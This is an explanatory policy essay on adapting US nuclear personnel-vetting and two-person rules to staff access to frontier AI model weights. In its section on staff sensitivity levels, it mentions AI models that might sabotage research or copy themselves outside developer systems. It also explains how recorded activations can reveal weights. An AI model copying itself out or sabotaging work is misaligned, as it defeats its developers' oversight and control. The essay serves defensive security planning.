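# Nuclear access authorization and two-person integrity as models for rules on access to frontier model weights

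## Nuclear personnel rules and the theft of model weights

Nuclear access authorization is the procedure by which the operator of a nuclear site decides whether a person may work there without an escort. Two-person integrity covers a smaller set of items. Nobody may be alone with such an item, and each of the two people present must be able to recognize a wrong act by the other. The United States developed both rules because a single trusted employee at a nuclear site can do damage on a scale that few other jobs allow. Companies that train the most capable AI models, often called frontier developers, now employ people in a comparable position. A model's weights are files that some staff have to work with, and one person with a copy could give the model to anyone. A government that wanted to regulate those staff could draw on the rules that nuclear regulators have spent decades writing about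 who may be alone with what. However, much of that text was written for fences, doors and heavy objects, and some of it fits files badly.

### What weights are, and why a copy matters

An AI model like the one behind ChatGPT consists mostly of a very long list of numbers. Training starts with numbers that do nothing useful and adjusts them, using a great deal of computation, until the model performs well. The finished numbers are called weights, and they determine how the model behaves, according to a Reuters report carried by NDTV. To run the model, a developer loads the weights onto specialized chips, which use them to turn a user's text into an answer. Anyone else with the weights, suitable software and enough chips can run the model without the developer.

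The reason for treating model weights differently from other company secrets is that a developer loses control of the model once a copy is stolen. Customers normally reach a frontier model through the developer's servers, where the developer can block dangerous requests, close an account or correct a fault. It can do none of this to a copy on someone else's machines. The holder can retrain the copy so that it no longer refuses anything, and can pass it on. The developer cannot recall it or even find out how many further copies exist.

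Two things limit the harm from stolen weights. Running a frontier model takes a lot of hardware, so a state or a large company gains more from a theft than a lone thief does. A stolen model also loses much of its commercial value as better ones appear. But neither limit undoes the theft, and a model that could help someone do serious damage when it was stolen can still do so a year later unless defenses have improved.

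Security staff use "insider" to mean anyone with authorized access who steals, sabotages or leaks, including people who act under pressure or because they were deceived. An insider who copies model weights therefore need not be a spy.

### The separate nuclear regimes

People often speak of nuclear personnel rules as one system. The United States has several, with different purposes and different people making the decisions.

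The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian nuclear plants and material, requires the operator of each power plant to run an access authorization program. According to the NRC's *Access Authorization Programs*, the operator must show that everyone with unescorted access is trustworthy and reliable, poses no unreasonable risk to public safety or the common defense, and poses no threat of disrupting the plant or committing radiological sabotage (deliberate damage that could expose the public to radiation). The operator checks each person's background and screens for drugs, alcohol and psychological problems, and a trained supervisor then watches for changes in behavior. The operator decides who gets access, while the NRC writes the standard and inspects.

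Weapons-usable material falls under a different set of rules, in which theft is a central concern. At the sites of the Department of Energy, which runs the US nuclear weapons complex, the government itself decides who gets access. The department's order on clearances, *Personnel Security* (2022), requires a Q authorization for access to Category I special nuclear material and a lower authorization, L, for Categories II and III. Special nuclear material is chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium, and Category I is the most sensitive grade. Q is also required for smaller lots that someone could credibly combine into a Category I quantity, so the grading takes account of repeated small thefts.

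A clearance under this order makes a person eligible for access, but the person must also have a need to know. No one gains access solely because of a job title or clearance. The order also forbids officials to process clearances merely so that a site can do without access controls or physical barriers. This counts against the idea that enough vetting would let an AI company relax its technical security. The department's background checks are very strict by most companies' standards, and it still uses vetting only to supplement access controls and barriers.

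Private companies that hold such material come under the NRC, which has stricter physical protection rules for formula quantities of strategic special nuclear material, meaning amounts large enough to matter for a bomb, than for power plants. Mixed-oxide fuel contains plutonium, so a reactor that uses it would ordinarily fall under the stricter rules. When the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2009) revised its reactor security requirements, it decided that the stricter rules were partly unnecessary for reactors using the fuel in concentrations of 20 percent or less, because the fuel assemblies are so large and heavy. For these reactors, it kept the ordinary sabotage rules and added a duty to protect the fuel from theft or diversion.

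People who work with nuclear weapons themselves are also subject to a reliability program, either the Department of Energy's Human Reliability Program or the armed forces' Personnel Reliability Program. These programs assess whether someone who already holds a clearance remains medically and psychologically fit for a particular duty.

Two-person control is not by definition part of any of these regimes, and this is the point on which they are most often confused. Access authorization determines who may be alone, while a two-person rule prevents anyone from being alone, even people who have passed every check. The newest NRC access rule, section 73.120 of the Code of Federal Regulations (*Access authorization program for commercial nuclear plants*), contains no two-person requirement. This doesn't show that plants never use one, because the NRC puts physical protection in other sections. The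 precedent for two-person control has to come from the rules on guarding particular material or weapons, not from access authorization, so anyone drafting an AI rule needs to justify the two measures separately.

The theft of weights resembles the theft of plutonium more than the sabotage of a reactor. If an employee deletes or corrupts the weights, the developer can restore them from a backup, provided it notices the damage (a subtle alteration is a harder problem), but a backup doesn't help if the employee steals a copy. The rules for weapons-usable material are therefore closest in purpose, while the rules for power plants are a closer match institutionally, because under them a private company vets its own staff to a public standard.

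### From the 1991 rule to the current text

The NRC published its access authorization rule for power plants, section 73.56, on May 29, 1991. Other NRC regulations also served some of its aims. A neighboring section covers criminal history checks, and a separate part on fitness for duty deals with impairment by drugs, alcohol and fatigue.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) tightened access rules more quickly after the attacks of September 11, 2001. By its own account, it advised plants on September 14 and again on October 6 to pay closer attention to who had access. On February 25, 2002, it ordered all plants to adopt some of these measures. A further order on January 7, 2003 dealt specifically with access authorization and took effect immediately, with some time allowed for the more complicated changes. The public cannot read all the details because the NRC protects the specifics of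 the post-2001 security enhancements as Safeguards Information, but the agency lists "more thorough employee background investigations" among the results.

Turning the orders into a general rule took much longer. The agency proposed one in October 2006, received 48 comment letters, held three public meetings, and finished in 2009. The rule took effect on May 26 of that year, and existing plants had until March 31, 2010 to comply. Parts of it matter a good deal for AI:

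- It extended access authorization to people with electronic means of harming a plant's safety, security or emergency preparedness, so a person no longer had to walk through a gate to come under the program.
- It widened behavioral observation, in which staff look out for worrying conduct in colleagues, and required fresh checks of criminal and credit records for everyone with unescorted access.
- It obliged reactor operators to share information with one another, which makes it harder for someone to lose access at one plant and quietly obtain it at the next.

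Employees also move often between AI companies, so the information-sharing duty may be one of the more useful nuclear rules to borrow.

By July 2026 the regulations also contained section 73.120, written for plants licensed under the newer Part 53. It applies only to operators that meet a further condition elsewhere in the security rules, and it does not change the rules for reactors with older Part 50 licenses. The section keeps the existing standard that people with access must be trustworthy and reliable, and it covers people who can act on the plant electronically "either on site or remotely." Colleagues may conduct behavioral observation by video. A reviewing official, the only person who may grant or end access, reviews each authorization every year, and the operator must repeat the FBI criminal record check at least every ten years.

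Section 73.120 does not list a psychological assessment, a requirement that the 2009 rule had strengthened for existing plants. Ten years is also a long time in an industry where few companies have had valuable weights for that long. Still, section 73.120 is short and already covers some people who never visit the site, so it is probably a better starting point for drafting an AI rule than the longer 2009 text.

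### Where weights differ from nuclear material

The largest difference is that stealing plutonium reduces the operator's stock. The operator can weigh and count its material, compare the result with its records and investigate a shortfall. Copying weights leaves the original file unchanged, so a developer can't detect the theft by checking that its file is intact.

The nearest substitute for a physical inventory is a log of every time someone reads or moves the weights file. Such a log is useful, but it covers only the routes that the developer thought to monitor, so it generally cannot reveal a loss that happened some other way, as an inventory can. The administrators who maintain the log may also be among the people whom the rule is meant to restrain.

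A thief can also steal model weights remotely over a network, whereas a fuel assembly has to be physically removed from the building. The NRC relaxed part of its theft rules for fuel assemblies because of their bulk alone. The size of a frontier model's files also gives some protection, because large files take longer to transfer and a developer can deliberately slow the transfer further. But unlike the bulk of a fuel assembly, a limit on transfer speed is a setting that somebody has the power to change.

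The nuclear rules on electronic access are less useful against the theft of model weights than they first appear. They cover people who could sabotage a plant remotely, but they did not need to cover anyone stealing nuclear material through the same connection.

Remote access also weakens the link between the person the company vetted and whoever is using the account. The security firm Hacktron AI told Reuters, in a report carried by NDTV, that in July 2026 three of its researchers used an Anthropic AI model to break into ChatGPT accounts belonging to several OpenAI employees. They reached some internal systems, including the shared store that holds most of OpenAI's code. OpenAI says that this store does not contain its model weights. But an intruder with a working employee account gets whatever access that account allows, and a background check on the employee does not prevent this. Vetting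 has to be combined with some way of confirming who is using the account.

Weights are easier to protect than nuclear material in some ways. A computer system can require two authorized people to approve a command before it runs (dual authorization), and this enforcement doesn't lapse through fatigue or inattention. A developer can also let people use weights inside an isolated environment, called a weight enclave, without letting them take a copy. There is no real equivalent for staff who handle nuclear metal in a workshop.

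### The insider cases so far

People who argue for stricter personnel rules at AI companies often cite two criminal cases. Neither is about model weights, and both have developed further since they first made headlines.

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Prosecutors alleged that between May 2022 and May 2023 he uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal cloud account. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* lists files on Google's chips, its networking hardware and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer, but no model weights. Ding also had an intern use his badge so that he would appear to be in the office while he was in China pitching his own company.

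In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. On August 20 Judge Vince Chhabria threw out all seven espionage convictions but left the trade-secret convictions in place. He found insufficient evidence that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, Reuters reported in *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). On September 1 Chhabria sentenced Ding to twelve months minus one day, above the standard range of zero to six months. Ding is appealing, and the State Department has sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

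The second case is at an earlier stage. Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi national, had worked at OpenAI as an engineer since July 2025. According to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), colleagues found a recorder around September 30, 2026, in a USB port behind the television in an executive conference room. It was hidden in toilet paper. Federal agents arrested Alfozan on October 9. He is charged with intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison, and has pleaded not guilty.

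Prosecutors' accounts of the evidence are not easy to reconcile. In November they said they knew of nothing to show that Alfozan had spied, taken trade secrets or worked for a foreign government, according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. Then, in a November 23 filing, they said that his computer held dozens of recordings of OpenAI conversations, many about what "may be trade secrets," and that he had been in frequent contact with people affiliated with the Saudi government, according to The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* (2026). Alfozan denies stealing secrets for Saudi Arabia.

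Judge Alex Tse was unconvinced that the charge justified keeping Alfozan in jail and ordered his release on a $1 million bond. "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," he said, according to The Times of Israel. Prosecutors asked the court to revoke that release, and a hearing was set for December 3, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026). The trial is scheduled for January 20, though the defense plans to seek a delay. According to The Free Press Journal's *Who Is Abdulrahman Alfozan?*, OpenAI has found no indication that Alfozan improperly accessed model weights, source code or customer data.

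A rule covering only people who handle weights might therefore have missed both men, depending on what else their jobs let them access. Ding began taking files about three years after Google hired him, while a Chinese startup was courting him, so even an excellent check at the time of hiring would probably have found nothing. Aviv Nahum, who runs a company that sells insider-risk software, says in a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint that verifying someone's identity and then trusting them misses threats that develop later. Ding's case supports that claim, though Nahum has a commercial interest in making it.

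AI companies take the threat seriously in some respects. OpenAI trains staff to expect strangers who befriend them at a playground or try to seduce them, and tells them to wipe their whiteboards. But several people familiar with the company told Reuters that employees had warned for years about weak internal controls, and that some came to think management cared more about keeping pace with competitors. Will DePue, a researcher who left in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security." OpenAI rejects that account and says it invests heavily in defending against insiders. If DePue is even partly right, the case for a government rule rests more on competition than on ignorance of the danger, because a common rule would slow every developer at once.

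None of this establishes whether an insider has ever taken a frontier model's weights. Court records are a poor guide because a developer may never notice that its weights were copied, or may notice and keep quiet for commercial or security reasons.

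## Deciding which people and which kinds of access the rule covers

Anyone writing a rule on access to weights has to decide early whom it covers, because each additional person adds to the cost of background checks, monitoring and other measures. US nuclear regulation does this in two ways. The rule for power plants lists places and systems and covers the people who can reach them, while the rule for weapons-usable material covers jobs in which someone could steal or sabotage something important. A developer that applied both methods to its own staff could easily end up with two very different lists of people.

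### How the nuclear rules draw the line

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Personnel access authorization requirements for nuclear power plants* (section 73.56) puts four groups of people under a plant's access authorization program:

- people who get unescorted access to the protected area, which is the guarded zone around the plant, or to the vital areas inside it, which hold the equipment that public safety depends on
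- people whose duties let them act on the plant electronically, on site or remotely, in ways that could harm its operational safety, security or emergency preparedness
- people who carry out the plant's protective strategy, such as armed officers and alarm station operators
- the reviewing official who decides on access, and contractors' staff who review applications

The operator can add anyone else it thinks should be there.

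The access authorization program doesn't have to cover someone who enters the protected area only with an escort. The clause on electronic access has no such exception on its face, so it covers an employee who could harm the plant through a computer, even if a colleague always sits alongside. This suits model weights, since nearly all contact with them is electronic. But the clause concerns harm to the plant, so a drafter adapting it for weights would have to name copying as a separate harm.

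The plant operator must recheck some people in the program more often than others. This group includes reactor operators and armed officers, but also network administrators, the IT staff who secure plant networks, and anyone who can grant access to others. The NRC's choice to put systems administrators in the same class as reactor operators is a useful precedent for AI companies, where the people who run storage and encryption keys may do no AI research.

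For each vital area, the operator must keep a list of the people who may enter unescorted in normal conditions. Completing the program doesn't put a person on every list. Each list may include only people with a continuing need to be in that area, and the manager who directs a person's work must approve their inclusion. The operator must update and re-approve each list at least every 31 days.

This list may be the easiest part of section 73.56 to carry over. A developer could keep one for each frontier model and make permissions lapse unless a manager renews them. An engineer who moved from safety research to product work would then lose access to the weights within about a month, even if no one suspected the engineer of anything. However, managers may renew every name out of habit.

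The rule for weapons-usable material works differently. Section 11.11 of the same title, which the legal website FindLaw reproduces, applies to companies that hold formula quantities of special nuclear material. Such a company must go through its jobs and identify each one in which a person could steal material or commit dangerous sabotage by:

- working alone
- working with someone who lacks the higher of two government authorizations, NRC-U
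- directing or coercing somebody else

Anyone in such a job needs NRC-U authorization. The regulation's examples include several groups of people who may never touch the material: all members of the security force, managers who can alter security procedures, and those who direct routine movements of material. Other jobs with unescorted access to the protected area require only the lower authorization, NRC-R.

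The part about accomplices has a neat consequence. Suppose two employees without NRC-U could steal material together. Each of them could then steal with the help of someone who lacks the authorization, so both jobs meet the definition and both employees should have needed NRC-U. If the company has drawn up its list correctly, any pair of thieves must include at least one person who has passed the stricter check. (The text speaks of a single accomplice. A drafter for weights might want to allow for several.)

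The part about directing others matters at least as much for AI. A chief executive may have no account on the storage system but still be able to order an administrator to make an exception. A rule based on account permissions would not cover the chief executive, but section 11.11 would cover any manager with that authority.

Under section 11.11, the company proposes the list of jobs in its security plan, but the NRC determines which jobs meet the definition. This makes it harder for a company to keep the list short by understating what its jobs involve. It also requires someone at the regulator to understand the company's systems well enough to disagree. That is probably harder with AI developers, which can change their internal tools in a week, than with a plant whose walls and vaults stay in place.

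### What each kind of weight access permits

To apply the job-based method to weights, a drafter has to separate several things that people lump together as "access."

| Kind of access | Theft | Sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the file | Complete theft of the model | None directly |
| Altering the file | None, if the permission is only for writing | Deletion, damage or a planted hidden behavior |
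| Administering storage or keys | Complete theft, by granting a permission or releasing a key | Anything that altering the file permits, plus switching off logs |
| Running the model with its internal activations visible | Often complete theft, depending on the tools | Little, if the tools can't change the weights |
| Fine-tuning the model | Often complete theft, depending on the tools | Removing refusals or planting a hidden behavior in a new version |
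| Querying the model through an interface | Imitation, by training another model on its answers | None to the model itself |

Activations are the intermediate numbers a model computes between receiving a prompt and giving an answer. Researchers record them to find out how the model produces its answers. Research code often runs in the same program as the weights and can read them, so someone who is meant to see only activations may be able to see the weights too.

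A tool that returns only activations can still reveal a model's weights. Much of a model consists of steps that multiply a list of *d* numbers, *x*, by a grid of weights, *W*, to give new numbers *y* = *Wx*. A researcher who records *x* and *y* for *d* sufficiently different inputs can solve the equations for *W*. If *d* is 10,000, that could take as few as 10,000 tokens, or about 7,500 words of text. Rounding errors complicate the calculation. The recordings also take up at least as much space as the weights they reveal, so a cap on outgoing data would still help. But a drafter shouldn't exempt researchers merely because their tools don't let them download the weights directly.

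Fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on extra data, varies in the same way. Developers let customers fine-tune some models through an online service without giving them the weights, but an employee who fine-tunes on the company's own machines may have access to the whole file. Sabotage by an employee could also do more harm, because the employee's version may become the one that everybody uses.

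Querying permits much less, though it still carries some risk. Staff can often query unreleased models that are more capable than the public version and refuse less, so a dishonest employee could misuse one without stealing anything. Someone could also collect a large number of answers and train an imitation of the model on them. Limiting each account's queries addresses this second risk more directly than a background check does.

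Developers have some control over which of these kinds of access a job involves. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the nonprofit research organization RAND, observed that most uses of weights don't require the freedom to read the whole file. If a developer builds tools that let people work with a model without being able to copy it, fewer jobs will meet a definition modeled on section 11.11.

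### Levels for systems and levels for staff

RAND also proposed the five security levels, SL1 to SL5, that AI companies and policy researchers now often cite. Each level describes the attackers a system can probably withstand: amateurs at SL1, professional opportunists at SL2, crime syndicates and insiders at SL3, ordinary operations by leading state hackers at SL4, and the top-priority operations of the most capable states at SL5. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

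Access to weights narrows from SL1 to SL5. SL1 requires little more than access controls and a log. At SL2 the developer stores weights only on servers, never on employees' own devices, and monitors copies across its network. At SL3 authorized staff reach the weights only through software that makes copying harder, and the developer reduces the number of people with access. At SL4 the developer isolates the storage and adds hardware that limits how fast data can leave. At SL5 all weights except those in production use sit on a completely isolated network, and nobody gets physical access without supervision.

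SL2's threat model excludes insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. A personnel rule would therefore do little good at a company still working toward SL2. If hundreds of people can copy the weights onto a laptop, the rule has to cover all of them.

The 32 experts RAND interviewed disagreed about how many people should have authorization. Some insisted that weights could not be secure unless a developer cut the number drastically, for example to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. RAND suggested that more restrictive interfaces would ease much of the conflict between security and productivity. That seems right for people who run standard jobs on a model, but less clearly so for those who need to examine its internals in ways nobody anticipated.

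RAND's levels apply to systems. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, take the highest of them as their target and add a separate scale for staff. Their text is a preliminary draft from a nonprofit task force that consulted security staff at several frontier developers. It would have a company assign every position a sensitivity level, from SenL-1 for baseline corporate access to SenL-5 for custodians of the weights, according to the position's access to protected models and critical security infrastructure. (SL5 is a property of a system and SenL-5 of a job, which is easy to mix up.) A companion document sets the exact boundaries. The obligations increase with the level:

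- At SenL-1 and SenL-2, employees sign a standard nondisclosure agreement and acknowledge monitoring.
- SenL-3 adds reporting of foreign contacts and limits on second jobs.
- SenL-4 adds notice of travel and an acknowledgment of dual authorization.
- SenL-5 adds special protocols for custodians and restrictions that continue after they leave.

Vetting and monitoring also become stricter, and at least one of the two people who approve an operation on the weights must be a SenL-5 custodian. This fits the reasoning about accomplices in section 11.11, because every pair of approvers must include someone from the most closely checked group.

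The federal government grades its own jobs in a similar way. *Sensitivity level designations and investigative requirements*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires agency heads to place each national security position at one of three levels, depending on the damage its holder could do.

Parts of the draft standard would need work before a government could adopt them. Companies would review the level of each position once a year and after significant changes, which is slow compared with the 31-day list at nuclear plants. Each company would also decide which of its models are capable enough to need SL5 protection. That makes sense in a voluntary standard, but under a binding rule a developer could exempt everyone by declaring that none of its models qualified.

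The draft's physical rules also fit poorly with its staff levels. Only people with SenL-5 may enter a Red Zone, the hardened area that houses the protected network, without an escort. But the draft puts every place from which staff can use the network inside a Red Zone. On that wording, a researcher who works on the network all day needs either a constant escort or SenL-5, which is meant for custodians. Either the custodian group would grow well beyond the low tens, or its members would spend much of their time escorting colleagues.

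Thiergart and colleagues also treat AI models that might sabotage research or copy themselves outside the developer's systems as a distinct kind of insider threat, though the draft has no measures specific to them yet. Nuclear access rules apply only to people. A developer can't check an AI agent's employment history, so a rule for weights should probably treat anything an agent can do as part of the access held by the employee who runs it.

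### An invented developer with 3,000 staff

Suppose a developer employs 3,000 people, of whom 1,200 query unreleased models. Of those 1,200, 300 need to see the model's internals or fine-tune it, and their research tools let them read the weights. Another 40 administer storage and keys. How many people the rule covers then depends almost entirely on its wording.

| Who the rule covers | Staff covered | Share of staff |
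|---|---|---|
| People who administer storage or keys | 40 | 1.3% |
| People who could steal or sabotage the weights alone or with an unchecked accomplice | 340 | 11% |
| Everyone who can query an unreleased model | 1,200 | 40% |
| Everyone with a company account | 3,000 | 100% |

The figure of 340 is a minimum. Section 11.11 would also bring in guards and the managers who can direct any of these people.

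A rule that covered only the 40 administrators would leave out 300 researchers who could take the same file, even though it would look strict and cost little. A foreign intelligence service could approach those researchers and would have little reason to approach an administrator. The rule would also leave out a help-desk worker who can reset an administrator's password, and data center technicians if they work for a cloud provider, since they aren't among the 3,000 staff. A drafter can avoid this last gap by defining the group by what people can do, regardless of who employs them.

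The developer could legitimately bring the number down from 340 by changing the tools. If the 300 researchers worked through an interface that returned results without releasing the weights, most of them could no longer steal the model without an administrator's help. Those who can change a version that goes to customers would still meet the sabotage part of the definition, unless somebody else had to check their changes. A definition based on capability therefore gives developers a reason to improve their technical security, because better tools spare their researchers the strictest checks. The regulator would need evidence that the tools keep the weights in. One of RAND's SL4 measures, in which the developer has people and automated systems try to get the weights out, could supply some of that evidence.

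If the rule covered all 1,200 people who query unreleased models, re-approving them every 31 days would take about 14,000 decisions a year, compared with about 470 for a list of 40. Managers with that many renewals would likely approve most of them without thinking, including the few that matter. The developer would also have to investigate hundreds of people who can't reach the weights.

A case from June 2026 shows what can happen when a government controls access to a model this broadly. According to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, the Commerce Department told Anthropic on June 12 that it would need a license to release two models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign person, including those inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't screen its users by nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide and cut off its own foreign employees too. The department lifted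 the controls on June 30, after two weeks of negotiation.

The letter was an export control, and a personnel rule need not exclude anyone by nationality. But a rule that covered every user of a model and delayed approval for foreign staff would affect largely the same people. Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology found that, as of July 2023, roughly 70 percent of leading AI researchers based in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated. Just Security recommends scaling checks to access: light screening for most employees, closer checks for those who query unreleased models or run dangerous-capability tests, and the most rigorous review for the few who could move raw weights or disable a model's safeguards. For the hypothetical developer, that would mean strict checks for between 40 and 340 of its 1,200 people, depending on its tools, and lighter checks for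 the rest.

It is hard to justify covering all 3,000 employees to protect the weights alone, but a developer has other things worth stealing. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) examines the methods and design knowledge that make AI systems better. These insights are spread across code, documents and people's memories, and an employee can give one away in a short conversation or by leaving a screen visible. Linwei Ding took material of this kind from Google, and a rule that covered only weights would not protect it.

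Extending the weights rule to the whole company would be a clumsy way to protect insights, because even a well-vetted employee can remember a technique and take it to the next job. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rely mainly on compartmentalization, dividing up knowledge so that fewer people hold a complete insight. At their higher levels, this involves isolated facilities and restrictions on remote work, travel and communication, all of which would disrupt ordinary research. A government that wanted to protect insights as well as weights would probably do better to write a separate rule for insights, with its own list of people.

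## Vetting people before they get access

Once a developer has listed the people who could steal or damage a model's weights, it has to decide which of them to trust. At a nuclear power plant, a reviewing official makes this decision using a file compiled by the operator. A private company could compile most of the same information on an AI researcher today. It is much less clear that this would expose someone working for a foreign state, because the NRC's checks screen mainly for dishonesty, crime, money trouble and psychological disturbance, and a competent spy may show none of these.

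A hypothetical researcher is well paid, has no debts or criminal record, and has spent the past three years at three AI companies. Five years ago, in graduate school, she became friends with a foreign intelligence officer, and she has since agreed to pass him material. She now applies for a job that would let her read the weights of an unreleased model.

### What goes into the file

The operator needs the applicant's signed consent before it starts checking their background. Under section 73.56 of the Code of Federal Regulations, the consent also allows the operator to share personal information, and the applicant may see and correct what the operator has collected. Applicants can withdraw consent at any time, which ends the application. The operator still completes any check it has already begun, records the reason the person gave, and shares the record with other operators, so an applicant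 can't hide the withdrawal from the next plant. A developer could ask for the same consent today, though its competitors would probably never learn of a withdrawal.

The applicant then discloses a personal history, and the operator verifies the applicant's identity. It validates the Social Security number and checks whether any fingerprint results it has match the claimed identity. A developer can already validate the number, which is a good way to catch an impostor who applies for a remote job under someone else's name. It wouldn't catch the researcher, because she is using her own name.

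The employment check covers three years, or the time since the applicant turned 18 if that is shorter. For the most recent year, the operator contacts every employer, however short the job. For the two years before that, it contacts whichever employer the applicant worked for longest in each calendar month. The applicant has to say why each job ended and whether the employer would rehire them. The operator also finds out what the applicant did while unemployed. If a former employer doesn't answer within three business days, the operator notes this and confirms the job through another source.

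A developer can do all of this too. It would confirm that the researcher held the jobs she listed, and it might learn more if a former employer had caught her downloading files she didn't need. But companies often give callers only a former employee's title and dates, and another source may confirm that she worked somewhere without knowing why she left. The three-year limit also leaves out the period when the intelligence officer befriended her. A longer limit would cover her time in graduate school, but a university registrar is unlikely to know who her friends were.

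The operator also evaluates the applicant's full credit history for signs of fraud and for what it suggests about the person's finances. A developer can buy a credit report if the applicant agrees. The report is most useful for spotting people whose debts make them vulnerable, and someone on a researcher's salary probably isn't one of them. Credit reports also list debts and not assets, so one wouldn't show a payment into a foreign account or an investor's offer to fund a startup. Linwei Ding, the engineer who took files from Google, was pitching his own company in China at the time, and a credit report wouldn't have shown that.

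The operator can't use close relatives or members of the applicant's household as references, and its questions must focus on the applicant's reputation for trustworthiness and reliability. The regulation doesn't require the operator to find references the applicant didn't suggest. A developer could improve on this with little effort by asking each reference for another name. A former colleague found this way might mention that the researcher kept asking about projects she didn't work on. More likely, colleagues would praise her work, since she has every reason to do it well.

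The criminal record check is the only element that a private developer can't reproduce. Section 73.57, in FindLaw's January 2025 version, requires the operator to fingerprint each person. The NRC passes the prints to the Attorney General and sends back whatever the FBI finds. Plant employees who already hold an active government clearance are exempt. An AI company has no such channel and would need a statute to get one. It can pay a firm to search court records by name, but that is less reliable than a fingerprint search. Neither search would find anything on the researcher. An FBI check mostly finds people the police have already caught, so it would find Ding now.

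Operators may use the FBI's information only to decide on access. They can't refuse someone solely because of an arrest that ended in an acquittal or a dismissed charge, or an arrest more than a year old with no recorded outcome. Before refusing anyone, an operator must show them the record and give them at least ten days to begin a challenge. Suppose a jury acquits Abdulrahman Alfozan, the former OpenAI engineer who has pleaded not guilty to bugging a conference room. An operator under this rule couldn't turn him away solely because of the arrest, but it could still consider what OpenAI told it about him.

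### The psychological assessment

Every applicant takes a standardized psychological test before getting access for the first time. A licensed psychologist or psychiatrist sets the score thresholds in advance, and anyone whose scores suggest a disturbance that might affect their reliability has a clinical interview. People in critical jobs, whom the operator must recheck more often, have the interview whatever their scores. At an AI company, these would probably be the people who run storage and manage encryption keys.

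A developer could hire a psychologist to do the same, but disability and privacy law restrict what an employer may ask. The assessment might identify an applicant whose judgment is seriously impaired or whose condition would make them unreliable under strain, but it offers no obvious way to identify a calm person with a secret loyalty. An intelligence service choosing which of two researchers to recruit would presumably prefer the steadier one, who is also more likely to pass.

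The biggest gap is that the NRC's list of checks doesn't include foreign contacts, foreign travel or money held abroad. An operator may ask about them, because the regulation lets it require any personal history the reviewing official needs, but it doesn't have to. This makes some sense at a power plant, where the main worry is sabotage and a state can't obtain a reactor by recruiting someone who runs it. Rules for model weights would have to add these questions. The invented researcher could lie, but a lie about regular trips to meet someone abroad gives an investigator something to check. If the developer discovers the lie later, it can end her access without having to prove that she stole anything.

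### The decision, the screeners and the right to a review

The reviewing official can't grant access until the file is complete and supports a finding that the person is trustworthy and reliable, but can refuse earlier if something disqualifying turns up. The information stays valid for 30 days, so an operator can't vet a large pool of candidates and choose from it a year later.

The NRC doesn't set a passing score or say how to weigh a bad debt against a good reference, so decisions depend heavily on the official's judgment. AI companies would have little experience to guide that judgment, and two developers could easily reach different decisions about the same researcher. A regulator could reduce these inconsistencies by publishing anonymized decisions with reasons, which would also show applicants what to expect.

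Section 73.56 also requires operators to vet the people who do the vetting. Outside screeners who collect information need an identity check, a search of local court records, a credit check, a three-year employment check and a character evaluation. Psychologists, staff who process applications and database managers must either join the access authorization program or pass a similar evaluation.

AI companies would have even more reason to do this. A vetting file on a researcher might contain debts, psychological test results and the names of relatives abroad, which is close to what an intelligence service would want to know before approaching someone. The people who run the vetting database should therefore be on the list of covered staff, even if they have no access to the weights. A developer that collects these files and protects them badly could leave its researchers more exposed than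 before.

If the operator turns down an applicant, the applicant has a right to know the grounds, to supply more information and to have an impartial internal review by managers independent of the original decision. The applicant doesn't get access during the review.

This right matters because vetting for rare events produces many false alarms. Suppose that one of the hypothetical developer's 340 people is a spy, and that the checks catch half of all spies and wrongly flag one honest person in 20. Real checks are probably less accurate. The developer would wrongly flag about 17 people and have an even chance of catching the spy. Some of the 17 could lose their jobs if nobody reviewed their cases, and a developer that knew most flags were wrong might start ignoring them.

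### What passes from one employer to the next

Nuclear workers change sites, and the NRC lets operators rely on one another's investigations. The checks that an operator must repeat depend on how long ago the person last had access. For someone who left on good terms, the main differences are these:

| Time since last access | What the next operator must do |
|---|---|
| Up to 30 days | Get consent, take a personal history and verify identity |
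| 31 to 365 days | Finish an employment check within five business days of restoring access |
| More than 365 days but less than three years | Check employment since access ended and repeat the psychological assessment |
| Three years or more | Start again from the beginning |

With a similar rule, an AI researcher who moved between two frontier developers within a month could get access to the new company's weights almost immediately. Staff in the industry change employers often, and shared records would make most checks after the first one short. People who worry that vetting slows hiring tend to have the first check in mind.

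If an applicant has signed a release, any operator that asks can also learn whether another operator denied them access or ended it unfavorably. Refusing to sign is grounds for denial. Someone with a denial on record must pass the full initial process before entering another plant, even with an escort, or acting on its systems, even under supervision. But one operator may transfer the FBI record to another only at the individual's written request.

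This might be the only part of the nuclear process that would catch the hypothetical researcher. Suppose her second employer noticed some odd downloads, couldn't prove anything, and let her leave quietly to avoid publicity. A reference who gave only dates and a job title wouldn't tell her third employer about the downloads. If the second employer had to record that it ended her access because of them, the next reviewing official would see the entry and could ask about it. Such a record would exist only if an employer noticed something.

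A shared record would also be harder on researchers than on plant workers. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, so one denial could shut someone out of most of the field. The companies also compete for the same people, and one could mark a departure as unfavorable to keep a researcher from joining a rival or to punish public criticism of its safety practices. Review by the same company's managers is weak protection against that. A rule for AI would probably need an outside body to hear appeals, and should limit the shared record to access decisions and the grounds for them, leaving out opinions about someone's work.

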